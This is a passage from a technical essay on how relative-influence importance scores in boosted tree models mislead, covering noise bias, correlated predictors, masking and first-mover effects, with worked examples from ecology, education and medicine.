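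Ridgeway measures the interaction between socioeconomic status and family structure with a statistic called H, due to Friedman and Popescu:

H² = Σ (f̄ⱼₖ − f̄ⱼ − f̄ₖ)² / Σ f̄ⱼₖ².

Here f̄ⱼₖ is the partial dependence on both predictors together, and the sums run over the records. H² is the fraction of the variation in the joint plot that the sum of the two separate plots doesn't capture. H is 0.08 for this pair, so H² is about 0.006. The two predictors' effects on the log odds are therefore nearly additive, although they have the two largest shares in the table. In the slower eel model, the strongest interaction was between summer temperature and rainy days upstream, which ranked first and sixth in the first model.

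### Why the shares need an accuracy figure beside them

The program divides each predictor's credit by the total credit, however small that total is. If one model reduces the squared error by 60 percent and another by 2 percent, the two predictors in each can still have shares of 80 and 20 percent. The shares sum to 100 percent even in the weak model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation (discussed in a later section).

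Readers therefore need to know how well the model predicts records it was not fitted to. The table compares each model's error on held-back records with the error from predicting the same value for every record.

| Model | Most influential predictors | Measure of error | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garnets | Gallium and zirconium | Absolute error | 57 |
| Shoppers | No small group | Absolute error | 40 |
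| Eels (700 trees) | Summer temperature, 24.4% | Deviance | 32 |
| Dropout | Socioeconomic status, 42.7% | Deviance | 14 |

The figure for the dropout model is calculated from Ridgeway's results. With the survey weights, about 6 percent of the students dropped out, and predicting that risk for everyone would give a deviance of about 0.456, compared with the model's cross-validated deviance of 0.3927. The two measures of error are not comparable, but the dropout model clearly leaves most of the uncertainty about individual students unresolved. A reader who saw only the 42.7 percent might think that socioeconomic status explains nearly half of dropping out.

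### Are the shares fractions of predictive performance?

Ridgeway writes that the shares represent "the fraction of predictive performance that is attributable to each feature". He adds that for the dropout model, which does not use squared error, the shares only approximate each predictor's part of the reduction in the loss.

This reading is exactly right in the previous section's example, where y = 4A + 2B. A had 80 percent of the influence, and a model without A would lose 80 percent of the reduction in squared error. But that example has no noise, and its predictors are uncorrelated and don't interact.

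With real data, part of the improvement on the training records does not carry over to new records. In the first eel model, the deviance fell from 1.006 to 0.439 on the training sites but only to 0.681 on held-back sites, so 57 percent of the improvement carried over. The shares include credit for splits that helped only on the training sites. They would still be right if every predictor lost the same proportion of its credit on new sites, but there is no reason to expect that.

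Elith and Leathwick warn against reporting a model's fit to the training data as its predictive performance. Their slower model had an AUC of 0.976 on the training sites, 0.879 in cross-validation and 0.861 on 500 separate sites. The AUC is the chance that a random site with eels gets a higher prediction than a random site without them, so guessing would score 0.5.

Interactions cause a different problem. Suppose there are four records, and B raises the outcome when A is 0 but lowers it when A is 1:

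| A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

A tree with three splits first splits on A, because the averages for A are 0.5 and 0.7 while both averages for B are 0.6. This split brings an improvement of only 0.04. The tree then splits each half on B, for an improvement of 0.5 each time, and fits the data perfectly. A gets 4 percent of the influence and B gets 96 percent. Yet an analyst who dropped A for its low share would lose all of the model's accuracy, because B is useless on its own.

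If two predictors are correlated, as socioeconomic status and parental education are, removing one may reduce the model's accuracy only slightly, even if it has a large share of the relative influence. To measure how much accuracy depends on a predictor, an analyst can refit the model without it and compare the two models' errors on held-out records.

### Why a large share is not evidence of a cause

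The survey method ranked fourth in the eel model. It may affect whether a survey team finds the eels, or teams may use different methods in different kinds of river. Either way, it helps predict the records, but changing the method would not bring eels to a river.

*Cr-pyrope garnets in the lithospheric mantle* (Griffin, Fisher and colleagues, 1999) reports that a garnet's chemistry records fluid movements in the mantle. A single event could have changed the gallium, zirconium and titanium together. Gallium would then predict titanium well without having any effect on it.

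Researchers can check an explanation against the true causes when they know them. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) does this for a model that predicts energy. The explanation of an ordinary model gave substantial importance to personnel, a variable that is correlated with energy but has no causal link to it. When the researchers trained XGBoost to follow the known causal structure, the model relied on the two actual causes and not on personnel.

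In medicine the causes are usually uncertain, so *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) compared importance scores with estimates of cause and effect. The study used health records from 4,799 men with heart failure and 2,534 men with no cardiovascular disease, covering 33 clinical variables such as age, weight and blood tests.

Hou and colleagues first used a neural network to turn each diagnosis into a score between 0 and 1, because the causal methods needed a continuous outcome. They left out the patients whom the network misclassified. They then ran two algorithms that estimate from the data which variables cause heart failure and which ones it affects. Only one of the algorithms assumes linear relationships. They also ranked the variables by their importance in a boosted-tree model and compared this ranking with one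 based on the estimated strength of each cause or effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| | Nonlinear method | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated causes of heart failure | 0.89 (12 variables) | 0.63 (9 variables, not significant) |
| Estimated effects of heart failure | 0.90 (11 variables) | 0.73 (17 variables) |

Importance correlates as highly with effects as it does with causes (0.89), so a high score alone doesn't show that a variable is a cause. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, ranked second in importance among the effects, and according to the nonlinear method, heart failure changed it more than any other variable. A doctor who mistook it for a cause because of its importance could end up treating a consequence of the disease.

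The causal estimates are unreliable. The linear method ranked age as the strongest effect of heart failure, which is impossible. It also ranked creatinine, another kidney test, as the strongest cause, whereas the nonlinear method classed it as an effect. Hou and colleagues trust the nonlinear method more, partly because it correctly ranks age first among the causes. But both methods used scores that the neural network had calculated from the same 33 variables, so some of the agreement with the boosted trees may only mean that two predictive models relied on the same information.

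A small share is not evidence against a cause either. Family income, for example, can have a small share because the model already includes the socioeconomic score. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) says that importance measures aim to capture a predictor's "direct effects" on the model's prediction, and cautions against reading these effects as causal when the data are observational. It suggests using the results to plan follow-up studies of whether other variables influence the high-scoring ones.

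Partial dependence plots do not solve this problem. The program changes the predictor only in the model's inputs, so the plots do not show what would happen if the predictor itself changed. Raskutti and colleagues tested a score based on how much the partial dependence curve varies. On one dataset, the score gave high importance to variables that had no causal effect but were correlated with variables that did.

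## Can predictors that carry no information score well?

A predictor unrelated to the outcome can take a large share of the relative influence, and if it offers many possible splits, it can outrank a predictor with a real but weak effect. This happens because the scores are calculated only from the training records, where an improvement in fit that arises by chance counts as much as one that reflects a real relationship.

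### How much credit noise earns

The split improvement is the squared gap between two averages multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if both groups have exactly the same average, which rarely happens. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2023) proves that the same holds for the more complicated gain in XGBoost and LightGBM. A useless predictor's total improvement therefore increases almost every time a tree splits on it, and no later split reduces that total.

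The expected amount is easy to work out for a split chosen in advance. Suppose that the residuals are pure noise, meaning that they are independent and have the same mean and the same variance σ² whatever the predictors' values. The split puts nₗ records on the left and nᵣ on the right. The two averages then differ only by chance, and their expected squared gap is

E[(ȳₗ − ȳᵣ)²] = σ²/nₗ + σ²/nᵣ = σ² · (nₗ + nᵣ) / (nₗnᵣ).

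The improvement multiplies this gap by nₗnᵣ / (nₗ + nᵣ), which cancels the fraction and leaves σ². The expected credit for a fixed split on noise is therefore the noise variance, regardless of the number of records or where the split falls.

If the two groups really differ by an amount δ, the expected improvement is

σ² + nₗnᵣ / (nₗ + nᵣ) · δ².

The real part of a split's credit grows with the number of records, while the part due to chance does not, so noise matters less in large datasets. It matters more in splits far down a tree, which divide small groups. Subsampling half of the records also halves the real part of the credit but leaves the chance part unchanged.

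### Why many possible splits are an advantage

The program tries every available split and keeps the best one, so a predictor with more available splits has more chances to fit the noise. The table shows the effect for normally distributed noise and independent splits. The last column gives the chance that the predictor beats another useless predictor with only one available split.

| Possible splits | Median of the best improvement | Chance of beating one split (%) |
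|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 σ² | 50 |
| 10 | 3.4 σ² | 91 |
| 100 | 7.3 σ² | 99 |

(The median for one split is below the mean of σ² because a few large values pull up the mean.)

The gap is smaller for a real numerical predictor, because neighbouring cut points divide the records in nearly the same way. A cut at an income of $25,000 and one at $25,100 may differ by a handful of people, so the second adds little to the chance of a lucky fit. Li and Melikechi (2026) nevertheless prove in *Just add noise* that the advantage keeps growing with the number of records. If no predictor is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous predictor rather than a categorical one approaches 1. The growth is very slow, however. The proof relies on the quantity 2 log log n, which is 3.9 for 1,000 records and 5.3 for a million.

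Categories with no natural order, such as postcodes or employers, are a much bigger problem. A program can divide 100 categories into two groups in 2⁹⁹ − 1 ways. Instead of trying them all, it can sort the categories by their average outcome and look for the best cut in the sorted list, as Adler and Painsky (2021) explain in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*. On pure noise, this separates the categories whose averages are high by chance from those whose averages are low by chance. With 100 equally common categories, the chance differences between their averages have an expected sum of squares of 99σ², and the best cut captures roughly 64 percent of it. A predictor that carries no information therefore produces an improvement of about 63σ².

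Researchers knew about this preference long before they measured it in boosting. White and Liu showed in 1994 that the usual criteria for choosing splits in single trees favour predictors with more values. In 2007, Strobl and colleagues found a similar bias in the importance scores of random forests, which average many separately grown trees. The scores favoured continuous predictors over categorical ones, and predictors with many categories over those with few.

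Chance cannot explain why the socioeconomic score ranks first in the dropout model, even though the score offers 2,554 of the 2,631 possible first splits. Its best split separates roughly a tenth of the students, whose dropout rate is about 17 points higher than that of the others. The improvement is around 600 times the noise variance, far more than even thousands of cut points could produce from noise. The bias toward predictors with many possible splits could still inflate the score's 42.7 percent somewhat, because the residuals contain less real signal in later passes.

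### Experiments with boosted models

Adler and Painsky tested boosting on artificial data adapted from Strobl and colleagues. Each dataset had 6,000 records and five predictors, one continuous and four categorical with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. They fitted 100 trees, each up to three levels deep, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no subsampling, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

In the first experiment, the outcome was a coin toss, unrelated to any predictor. With both Friedman's algorithm and LightGBM, the predictors with 50 and 100 categories together accounted for almost 90 percent of the total improvement. The continuous predictor scored far lower, even though it had thousands of distinct values. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the score depends on how freely the program can regroup the records.

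In the second experiment, the predictor with ten categories was informative. The outcome was 1 with probability 0.7 in five of its categories and 0.3 in the other five. The table shows its share of the importance, which would be 100 percent under a perfect measure.

| Method | Share of the only informative predictor (%) |
|---|---|
| Friedman's algorithm | 37 |
| LightGBM | 42 |
| CatBoost (default measure) | 91 |
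| Cross-validated splits | 99.5 |

This is a strong effect, yet under Friedman's algorithm the four useless predictors together received 63 percent of the credit. The learning rate partly explains this. At the start, a split on the informative predictor gives an improvement of about 240, compared with about 13 for the best grouping of the 100 useless categories. Each pass removes about a tenth of the real gap, as in the earlier worked example. After about 14 passes, the improvement from the informative predictor falls below 13, with most of the 100 trees still to be built.

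Adler and Painsky then looked at real data in the Amazon dataset, which has 32,769 records of whether an employee should get access to a resource, such as a computer system. One of its nine predictors identifies the resource and has 7,518 categories. It scored highly with every method except cross-validated splits. When they refitted the models without it, Friedman's algorithm and LightGBM predicted better.

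The result was even more extreme on the Criteo dataset, which records whether people clicked on online advertisements. In a sample of 30,000 records, half of them clicks, one predictor, the address of the user's device, had 25,573 categories. Friedman's algorithm gave this predictor nearly all the influence, but the model predicted held-back records worse than guessing. Its log loss, which is half its deviance, was 0.915, compared with 0.693 for predicting a 50 percent chance for everyone.

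*Prioritizing removals of a highly cryptic invasive species using machine learning* uses a boosted model to study how well surveys work in a Florida python removal programme. Contractor identity ranked first, with a relative influence of 33.7 percent, ahead of survey length, with 10.1 percent. Contractors may well differ in skill or method, as the study suggests, but a predictor that names people also has many categories, and the many ways to group them can raise its score. To judge the 33.7 percent, a reader would need to know how many contractors there were and whether their identity improved predictions for new surveys.

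### Judging a split on other records

Adler and Painsky's remedy changes how the program chooses splits. At each split, the program compares the predictors by cross-validation, finding each one's best split on four fifths of the records and measuring the error on the remaining fifth. It then chooses the predictor with the lowest average error and finds that predictor's best split on all the records. If no predictor lowers the estimated error, the branch stops growing. In the coin-toss experiment, the trees did not split, so every predictor scored zero.

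The method takes extra computing time but loses little accuracy. On ten real datasets, its errors were mostly close to those of the best program, and on the KDD upselling data they were half those of Friedman's algorithm. It did somewhat worse than LightGBM on bike rentals (0.255 compared with 0.238).

Zhang and colleagues offer a measure that analysts can also apply to an existing model. They illustrate the problem with a yes-or-no predictor X₁, a predictor X₂ with six categories and a continuous predictor X₃. The outcome is 0.1X₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, so X₂ and X₃ are useless. Over 1,000 repetitions, both typically scored higher than X₁. The formula above suggests why. If there were 1,000 records, half with each value of X₁, the expected improvement from a split on X₁ would be 1 + 250 × 0.1² = 3.5, about the same as from the best of ten independent splits on a useless predictor.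 X₁ also allows only one split, whereas each new tree can split X₃ at many different points.

It isn't enough to put new records into the ordinary formula. This removes the advantage of choosing the luckiest split, but the squared gap still averages more than zero on noise. Zhang and colleagues avoid the square by multiplying a sum from the training records by an average from the held-out records. For squared error, and leaving out a constant factor, their unbiased gain is

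Sₗ · ȳ′ₗ + Sᵣ · ȳ′ᵣ − S · ȳ′.

Here Sₗ, Sᵣ and S are the sums of the training residuals on the left, on the right and before the split, and ȳ′ₗ, ȳ′ᵣ and ȳ′ are the corresponding averages on held-out records. If the predictor is useless, the three held-out averages have the same expected value, and since Sₗ + Sᵣ = S, the expected gain is zero. A split that looks good on the training records by chance now has an even chance of a negative score, so the scores cancel out over many splits instead of accumulating. With subsampling, the records left out of a tree can serve as its held-out records.

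In the three-predictor example, X₁ came first under this measure and the other two averaged zero. Zhang and colleagues also compared four measures on 14 real datasets with more than 30 predictors each. For each measure, they kept only the top 10, 20 or 30 percent of predictors and refitted the model. The unbiased gain had an average rank of 1.43, where 1 is best, and the ordinary gain had 2.71. The correction therefore seems to help choose predictors in real data, although 14 datasets is a small sample.

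They also built the idea into the boosting algorithm. The resulting program uses one third of the records to set the cut point for each predictor, another third to choose the predictor, and the last third to decide whether to split at all. Across 60 datasets, it predicted better on average than XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. In one of these datasets, on how chemicals build up in living tissue, removing a predictor with 224 categories improved LightGBM's accuracy but barely changed the new program's.

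Li and Melikechi propose the much simpler method of coding each category as a whole number and adding a tiny random amount to every value, so that a yes-or-no predictor has as many distinct values as a continuous one. This gives predictors equal opportunity to fit noise, but fitting noise can still raise their influence scores.

They tested the method on artificial data with 200 records and 50 predictors, half continuous and half yes-or-no. Ten of the predictors affected the outcome. For random forests in the simplest setting, the method raised the chance that a relevant predictor outscored an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94. For XGBoost, that chance fell from 0.86 to 0.84, and the differences in the other settings were also small. Their theory covers ordinary trees, including those grown until they fit the training records perfectly. In such fully grown trees, continuous predictors absorb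 all the noise. Boosting usually stops its trees much earlier, which may be why the method improves XGBoost's rankings so little.

### The rule of 100 divided by the number of predictors

Most analysts use standard software and need a way to tell which scores are too low to take seriously. One rule is to keep a predictor only if its share of the total influence exceeds 100 percent divided by the number of predictors. *Parsing human and biophysical drivers of coral reef regimes* (Jouffray, Wedding and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to models of 620 reef sites in Hawaii. The models use 20 predictors to predict which of four states a reef is in, so the threshold is 5 percent. The paper describes this as the influence "expected by chance" but gives no derivation, and cites Müller, Leitão and Sikor (2013), *Comparing the determinants of cropland abandonment in Albania and Romania*, for the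 rule.

Li and Melikechi show that if all the predictors are continuous, unrelated to the outcome and statistically interchangeable, each one's expected share is 100 divided by the number of predictors. This follows from symmetry, since the shares add up to 100 and no predictor has an advantage. The proof is for ensembles of ordinary trees, but the same argument should work for boosting.

An average is a poor threshold, though. Unless all the shares are equal, at least one predictor is above the average, even if the outcome is a coin toss. The average also differs between types of predictor. In Adler and Painsky's first experiment, the threshold would be 20 percent, and the two useless predictors with the most categories averaged almost 45 percent.

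The rule also rejects predictors that matter. All ten predictors in Friedman's linear test affect the outcome, but only four have an ideal share above 10 percent without the square root, and five with it. A strong predictor pushes the others below the threshold by taking up most of the total. Adding useless predictors lowers the threshold and makes the rule easier to pass. If an analyst adds 20 to a model with 20, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 percent.

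In the reef study, the rule affects the main result. For the most degraded type of reef, three human predictors (two kinds of fishing and waste water) and two natural ones (seafloor complexity and depth) passed. Jouffray and colleagues rescaled these five to 100 percent and reported that human predictors had 57 percent of the influence. The 15 predictors they left out had 32.5 percent of the original total. If they had counted every predictor, the human share could have been between 39 and 71 percent. Two of the human predictors are yes-or-no variables, which have fewer opportunities than the others to reach 5 percent by chance.

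### Random predictors and shuffled outcomes

Analysts can get a better benchmark from their own data. A common method is to add a column of random numbers to the predictors, refit the model and distrust any predictor that scores lower than the random column. But another useless predictor of the same type has an even chance of outscoring that column, and with ten such predictors, the chance that at least one does is 10 in 11. It is therefore better to repeat the test with many random columns.

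The benchmark also has to resemble the predictor under test. A column of random numbers is a fair comparison for income but far too easy to beat for a predictor with 100 unordered categories. Li and Melikechi therefore add a shuffled copy of every predictor, which has the same values but no relation to the outcome. They use the copies to check a selection method meant to keep false choices to about 10 percent. With XGBoost's scores on thyroid disease data, the method selected an average of 2.7 of the 25 shuffled copies, all of them continuous. On six other datasets, the average was 0.6 or less.

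Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle the outcome and refit the model, perhaps several hundred times. This makes every predictor useless while preserving its values and its correlations with the others. The refits show how high each predictor scores by chance, so the threshold is higher for a predictor with 100 categories than for a yes-or-no one. A useless predictor has a 1 in 100 chance of a real score that exceeds all its scores from 99 refits. With 20 useless predictors and a 5 percent limit, one would still pass on average.

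The comparison has to use the raw improvements, because the percentages also add up to 100 in models fitted to shuffled outcomes. In the dropout model, parental education has a share of 2.7 percent, while the average share of the 14 predictors after shuffling would be 7.1 percent. Parental education could easily look worse than chance just because socioeconomic status takes so much of the real total. The number of trees also has to stay the same, since cross-validation on a shuffled outcome would usually stop boosting almost at once. A high score in this test shows only that the predictor is related to the outcome in some way, possibly through another predictor.

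Jouffray and colleagues ran such a test, but only for interactions. They randomly resampled the reef states, refitted each model 100 times and compared the strongest interactions with those in the refitted models. They could have used the same refits to estimate how much influence each of the 20 predictors would get by chance, instead of applying the 5 percent rule to all of them.

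## What happens to the scores when predictors are correlated?

When predictors carry largely the same information, a tree can split on any of them with similar results. Their relative influence may be divided among them, so that each looks weak, or concentrated on one, so that the others look irrelevant. The model's predictions can be the same in both cases, and a reader cannot tell from the table of scores which has happened.

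### One predictor entered five times

In the earlier example, where y = 4A + 2B, A had 80 percent of the influence and B had 20 percent. Suppose the data now contain five identical columns of A. Splitting on any copy brings the same improvement, so the scores depend on how the program breaks ties.

| Predictor | Copies share the credit evenly (%) | First copy takes all the credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
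| First copy of A | 16 | 80 |
| Each of the other four copies | 16 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 20 |

If the program picks a copy at random each time, the copies get 16 percent each on average. B then ranks first, although A's effect is twice as large. The rule of keeping only predictors that score above 100 percent divided by the number of predictors would set the threshold at 16.7 percent here, rejecting every copy of A and keeping only B. If the program always takes the first column, that copy gets the full 80 percent and the other four get nothing.

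Both models make the same predictions as long as the five columns agree. Their predictions would differ for a new record with a typing error in the first column, because the error would change all of A's contribution in one model and only part of it in the other. Each set of scores therefore describes its model correctly, but neither shows how much A matters compared with B.

An analyst who knows which columns belong together can add up their shares. The copies of A total 80 percent whether one copy gets all the credit or they split it evenly. This works only without the square root in Friedman's formula. With the square root, the total is 67 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second, because the sum of several square roots is larger than the square root of the sum.

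### Masking

Real predictors are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose there are 400 records, 100 for each combination of A and B, and a third predictor, C, that equals A in 95 percent of the records for each combination. The correlation between A and C is 0.9. At the start, a split on A creates two groups whose averages differ by 4, for an improvement of 1,600. A split on C creates groups whose averages differ by 3.6, for an improvement of 1,296, and a split on B gives an improvement of 400.

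With one-split trees, the program never chooses C. Each pass on A shrinks C's gap in the same proportion as A's, so C stays 10 percent behind. The final shares are 80 percent for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. But if the analyst deletes A and refits the model, C gets 76 percent.

C has a score of zero because the program chose a correlated predictor for the splits, an effect called masking. C may still be related to the outcome. A predictor's share also depends on which other predictors the analyst included, so two studies with different predictors can report very different shares for the same variable.

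In the dropout model, the socioeconomic score probably masks parental education. The score is the top predictor, with 42.7 percent of the influence, while parental education has only 2.7 percent. According to *Battles Code Book* (2012), an extract from the survey's documentation, the survey's socioeconomic score combines each parent's education and occupation with family income, all taken from the parents' questionnaire. For the 8.1 percent of participants with no parental data, it uses the student's own answers, with a count of household possessions in place of income. The extract has 11,384 valid scores between −2.88 and 2.56. Ridgeway's data have 11,381 students and the same range, so the two scores are almost certainly the same variable.

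The five components of the combined score probably count equally. NCES's *Mathematics Coursetaking and Achievement at the End of High School* describes a comparable score from a later survey in which they do (NCES is the US government's education statistics agency). If so, parental education makes up two fifths of the model's strongest predictor. Parental education's separate share of 2.7 percent reflects only what it adds when the program can already split on the combined score. The combined score also has an advantage because it offers far more possible splits than a handful of education levels.

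Parental education's low score therefore does not show that it hardly matters for dropping out. The same is true of family income, at 8.8 percent. The three predictors together have 54.2 percent of the influence, which is safer to report than their separate scores but does not show how much comes from education, income or occupation. The parents' occupations are not among the other 13 predictors, so any influence they have can appear only under the socioeconomic score or a predictor correlated with it.

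Family structure and parents' marital status also overlap. Masking may be why the one-split model uses family structure but not marital status, although the two models also differ in other settings.

### Surrogate splits and Friedman's argument

Statisticians knew about masking in single trees long before gradient boosting. Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone addressed it in 1983 with surrogate splits. For each split in the tree, the program searches every other predictor for the split that comes closest to sending the same records left and right. It then credits each of those predictors with the improvement its surrogate split would have made. In the example with 400 records, C would get 1,296 for the split on A even though the tree never uses C.

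Including surrogate splits in the scores reveals predictors masked by correlated ones, but it counts the same reduction in error more than once. The scores therefore no longer add up to the total reduction, so a percentage can't be read as a predictor's share of it.

In his 2001 paper, Friedman left surrogate splits out of the formula for boosted models. He argued that they help most with a single tree, whose small size gives predictors few chances to appear in a split. Boosting gives them vastly more chances, so he considered it "correspondingly less essential" to unmask predictors hidden by correlated ones.

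The argument works if each correlated predictor carries some information that the others don't. Once the model has used most of the first predictor's information, the second's own contribution stands out in the residuals, and a later tree can use it. But C adds no information to A, so it would still score zero no matter how many passes the model made. Exact copies don't benefit either, because they tie again on every pass. Friedman's linear test doesn't show whether the argument holds, because its predictors were uncorrelated.

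### Does an early split give a lasting advantage?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that a long series of trees can make the problem worse. Suppose the first tree splits on one member of a correlated group, perhaps because of a tiny numerical difference. This removes part of the signal the group shares, so every member becomes less useful to the next tree. According to the paper, the member chosen first loses slightly less than the others, which makes it more likely to be chosen again. Over hundreds of trees, that predictor accumulates credit even though its initial lead was arbitrary.

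The paper's simplest mathematical example does not show that a predictor gains an advantage from being fitted first. The example replaces each tree with a straight line fitted to one predictor, and the outcome depends only on A, which has a correlation of ρ with B. After a first pass on A, another pass on A would reduce the error 1/ρ² times as much as a pass on B, or 1.23 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. But this ratio is the same before the first pass, so A's advantage comes from the outcome's dependence on A rather than from the order of fitting.

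If the outcome depends equally on A and B, a pass on one predictor in this simple model leaves the other slightly more useful for the next pass. A pass on A with learning rate η multiplies A's covariance with the residuals by 1 − η and B's by the larger factor 1 − ηρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the factors are 0.90 and 0.91, so the next pass uses B. The two predictors alternate and share the credit almost equally, much as Friedman's argument would suggest.

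Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They attribute the concentration in real models to three things the simple example leaves out: trees split at thresholds, the first split in a tree affects which later ones are useful, and many programs offer each tree only some of the predictors. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a first-mover effect comes from experiments, not a derivation.

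The paper's main experiment uses artificial data with 5,000 records and 50 predictors in ten groups of five. The outcome depends on the average of each group, with coefficients from 2.0 down to 0, so all five members of a group have the same effect. The correlation within groups ranges from 0 to 0.95, with 50 repetitions at each level, each on new data. The models are from XGBoost. The importance measure is the mean absolute Shapley contribution over held-out records, not split improvement.

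The table shows ranking stability, measured as the average rank correlation between the rankings from two repetitions. The tuned model is the best of 30 models with different settings, and the very large model has about 15,000 trees. The last two columns use Shapley contributions averaged over separately trained models.

| Correlation within groups | One tuned model | One very large model | Average over 30 random seeds | Average over varied models |
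|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

At high correlations, the single models become less stable, but the averages do not. The differences look small because rank correlation is not very sensitive here to the order within groups. Stability would still be 0.99 if the ten groups always came in the right order and the order within each group was completely random.

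The top of the ranking changes much more. At a correlation of 0.9, the top five predictors in two repetitions overlapped by about 55 percent for the tuned model and 43 percent for the very large one. The overlap was 86 percent for the average over varied models and 92 percent for the average over seeds.

Some of this variation comes from the new data in each repetition, and some from the random seed used in training. To separate the two, Caraker and colleagues combined seven datasets with seven seeds. For the tuned model, changing the seed accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the scores and changing the data for 38 percent, but an analyst with a single dataset and a single model would see neither effect.

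The very large model's instability is weaker evidence for the first-mover effect than it may seem, because some of it probably has nothing to do with correlation. The model was already the least stable at a correlation of 0. It also predicted worse than the tuned model at every level of correlation. At 0.9, its typical error was 0.733, compared with 0.613 for the tuned model (random noise alone would give 0.5).

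A more direct experiment varies only the number of trees and measures the share of a group's importance that goes to its top member, which would be 20 percent if the importance were divided evenly. This share rose steadily with the number of trees in a single model, but stayed flat in an average over independent models with the same total number of trees.

This is good evidence that giving correlated predictors more chances to appear does not remove the problem, and that adding trees to one model can make it worse. It does not quite refute Friedman, because he compared boosting with single trees and the paper does not test that comparison.

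### Would relative influence show the same effect?

Relative influence, which the experiments do not measure, should be at least as sensitive to the order of the splits as the quantities they do measure. The improvement from a split depends on the square of the remaining gap, so early passes receive much more credit than late ones.

Suppose there are two exact copies of A, the learning rate is 0.1, and the first ten passes on A use one copy and the next ten use the other. Each pass removes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first copy accounts for 74 percent of A's effect in the finished model and the second for 26 percent. These are also their shares of A's total Shapley contribution. But the first copy gets 89 percent of the split improvement and the second gets 11 percent. Taking square roots before scaling would give 74 and 26 percent, but gbm and scikit-learn don't do this.

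### Sampling predictors for each tree

Many programs can restrict each tree to a random subset of the predictors. When a tree cannot use the dominant member of a correlated group, it may split on another member, which then gets some of the relative influence.

Suppose again that there are two copies of A and that the program always breaks ties in favor of the first. Without sampling, the shares are 80 percent for the first copy, 0 for the second and 20 for B. If each predictor instead has an independent even chance of being available to a tree, the tree can use the first copy whenever it is available, and uses the second only when the second is available and the first is not. The first copy therefore gets two thirds of the splits on A, and the shares become 53, 27 and 20 percent on average.

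Sampling thus uncovers masked predictors, but it also divides the credit among more predictors. With ten copies, each with a 10 percent chance of being available, even the first would average about 12 percent, below B's 20 percent. Sampling also doesn't make the ranking reliable. In the very large model, each tree could use only 10 to 50 percent of the predictors, and that model was still the least stable. Caraker and colleagues write that sampling leaves the early advantage "attenuated—but not eliminated".

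In the dropout model, Ridgeway made all 14 predictors available to every tree, so the socioeconomic score was a candidate for every split. Refitting the model with only a sample of the predictors for each tree would probably raise the shares of parental education and income, even if the predictions stayed much the same.

### Averaging over independent models

If an arbitrary early choice determines which predictor gets the credit, that choice should vary between separately trained models, and averaging their scores should cancel much of the difference. The simplest way to do this is to train 30 models with the same settings but different random seeds and average their scores.

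Caraker and colleagues also propose a more elaborate method, DASH, which trains 200 models with random settings and discards those that predict noticeably worse than the best. From the rest, it selects up to 30 that rely on different predictors, usually about 12 in the main experiment, and averages their Shapley contributions. This average, listed as "average over varied models" in the table above, was no more stable than the average over seeds on those data, which suggests that the independence of the models matters more than how they are selected.

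The three real datasets show how much the benefit depends on the data. With these datasets, the records stayed the same in every repetition and only the training changed.

| Dataset | One tuned model | Average over seeds | Average over varied models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

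The breast cancer data have 30 predictors taken from images of tumour cells. They include radius, perimeter and area, which all describe size, and 21 pairs of predictors have correlations stronger than 0.9. With a stability of 0.376, an analyst who repeats the same procedure on the same patients could easily publish a quite different ranking. Searching 200 settings instead of 30 for the best model lowered the stability to 0.339. The settings of the winning model changed between repetitions, so early splits are not the only source of the instability. For the housing data, which have only eight predictors and milder correlations, the improvement from DASH was not statistically significant.

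A stable ranking may still be inaccurate. The paper also reports an accuracy score for the artificial data, but the score assumes that a group's true importance is divided equally among its members. Caraker and colleagues point out that other divisions are valid. If a model uses A and ignores a correlated B, for example, A can legitimately receive all the credit. Their accuracy score therefore measures agreement with an even division, which averaging tends to produce anyway. The stability figures do not depend on this assumption.

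Averaging can also credit the wrong predictor. In another test, only one of two correlated predictors affected the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the predictor with no effect received 6.8 percent of the credit from a single tuned model, 7.4 percent from the average over seeds and 8.9 percent from DASH. At 0.95, it received 17.3 percent from DASH.

The average also describes a set of models rather than the one that makes the predictions. Caraker and colleagues suggest using the average to check a model's ranking, while still using that model for predictions. The next section discusses their related theorem on whether a ranking from a single model could avoid the problem.

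### When predictors with no effect rank first

Correlation can also put several predictors with no effect of their own at the top of the table. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give an example with a random forest. The outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus random noise with a variance of 1. Three other predictors have no effect on the outcome, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, X₂ and each of the other two.

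The simulation used 1,000 records and a forest limited to two randomly selected predictors at each split, with scores averaged over 1,000 runs. Like relative influence, these scores measure the reduction in squared error from each predictor's splits. When X₁ and X₂ also had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, they scored highest. When their correlation was only 0.5, all three predictors without an effect outscored them.

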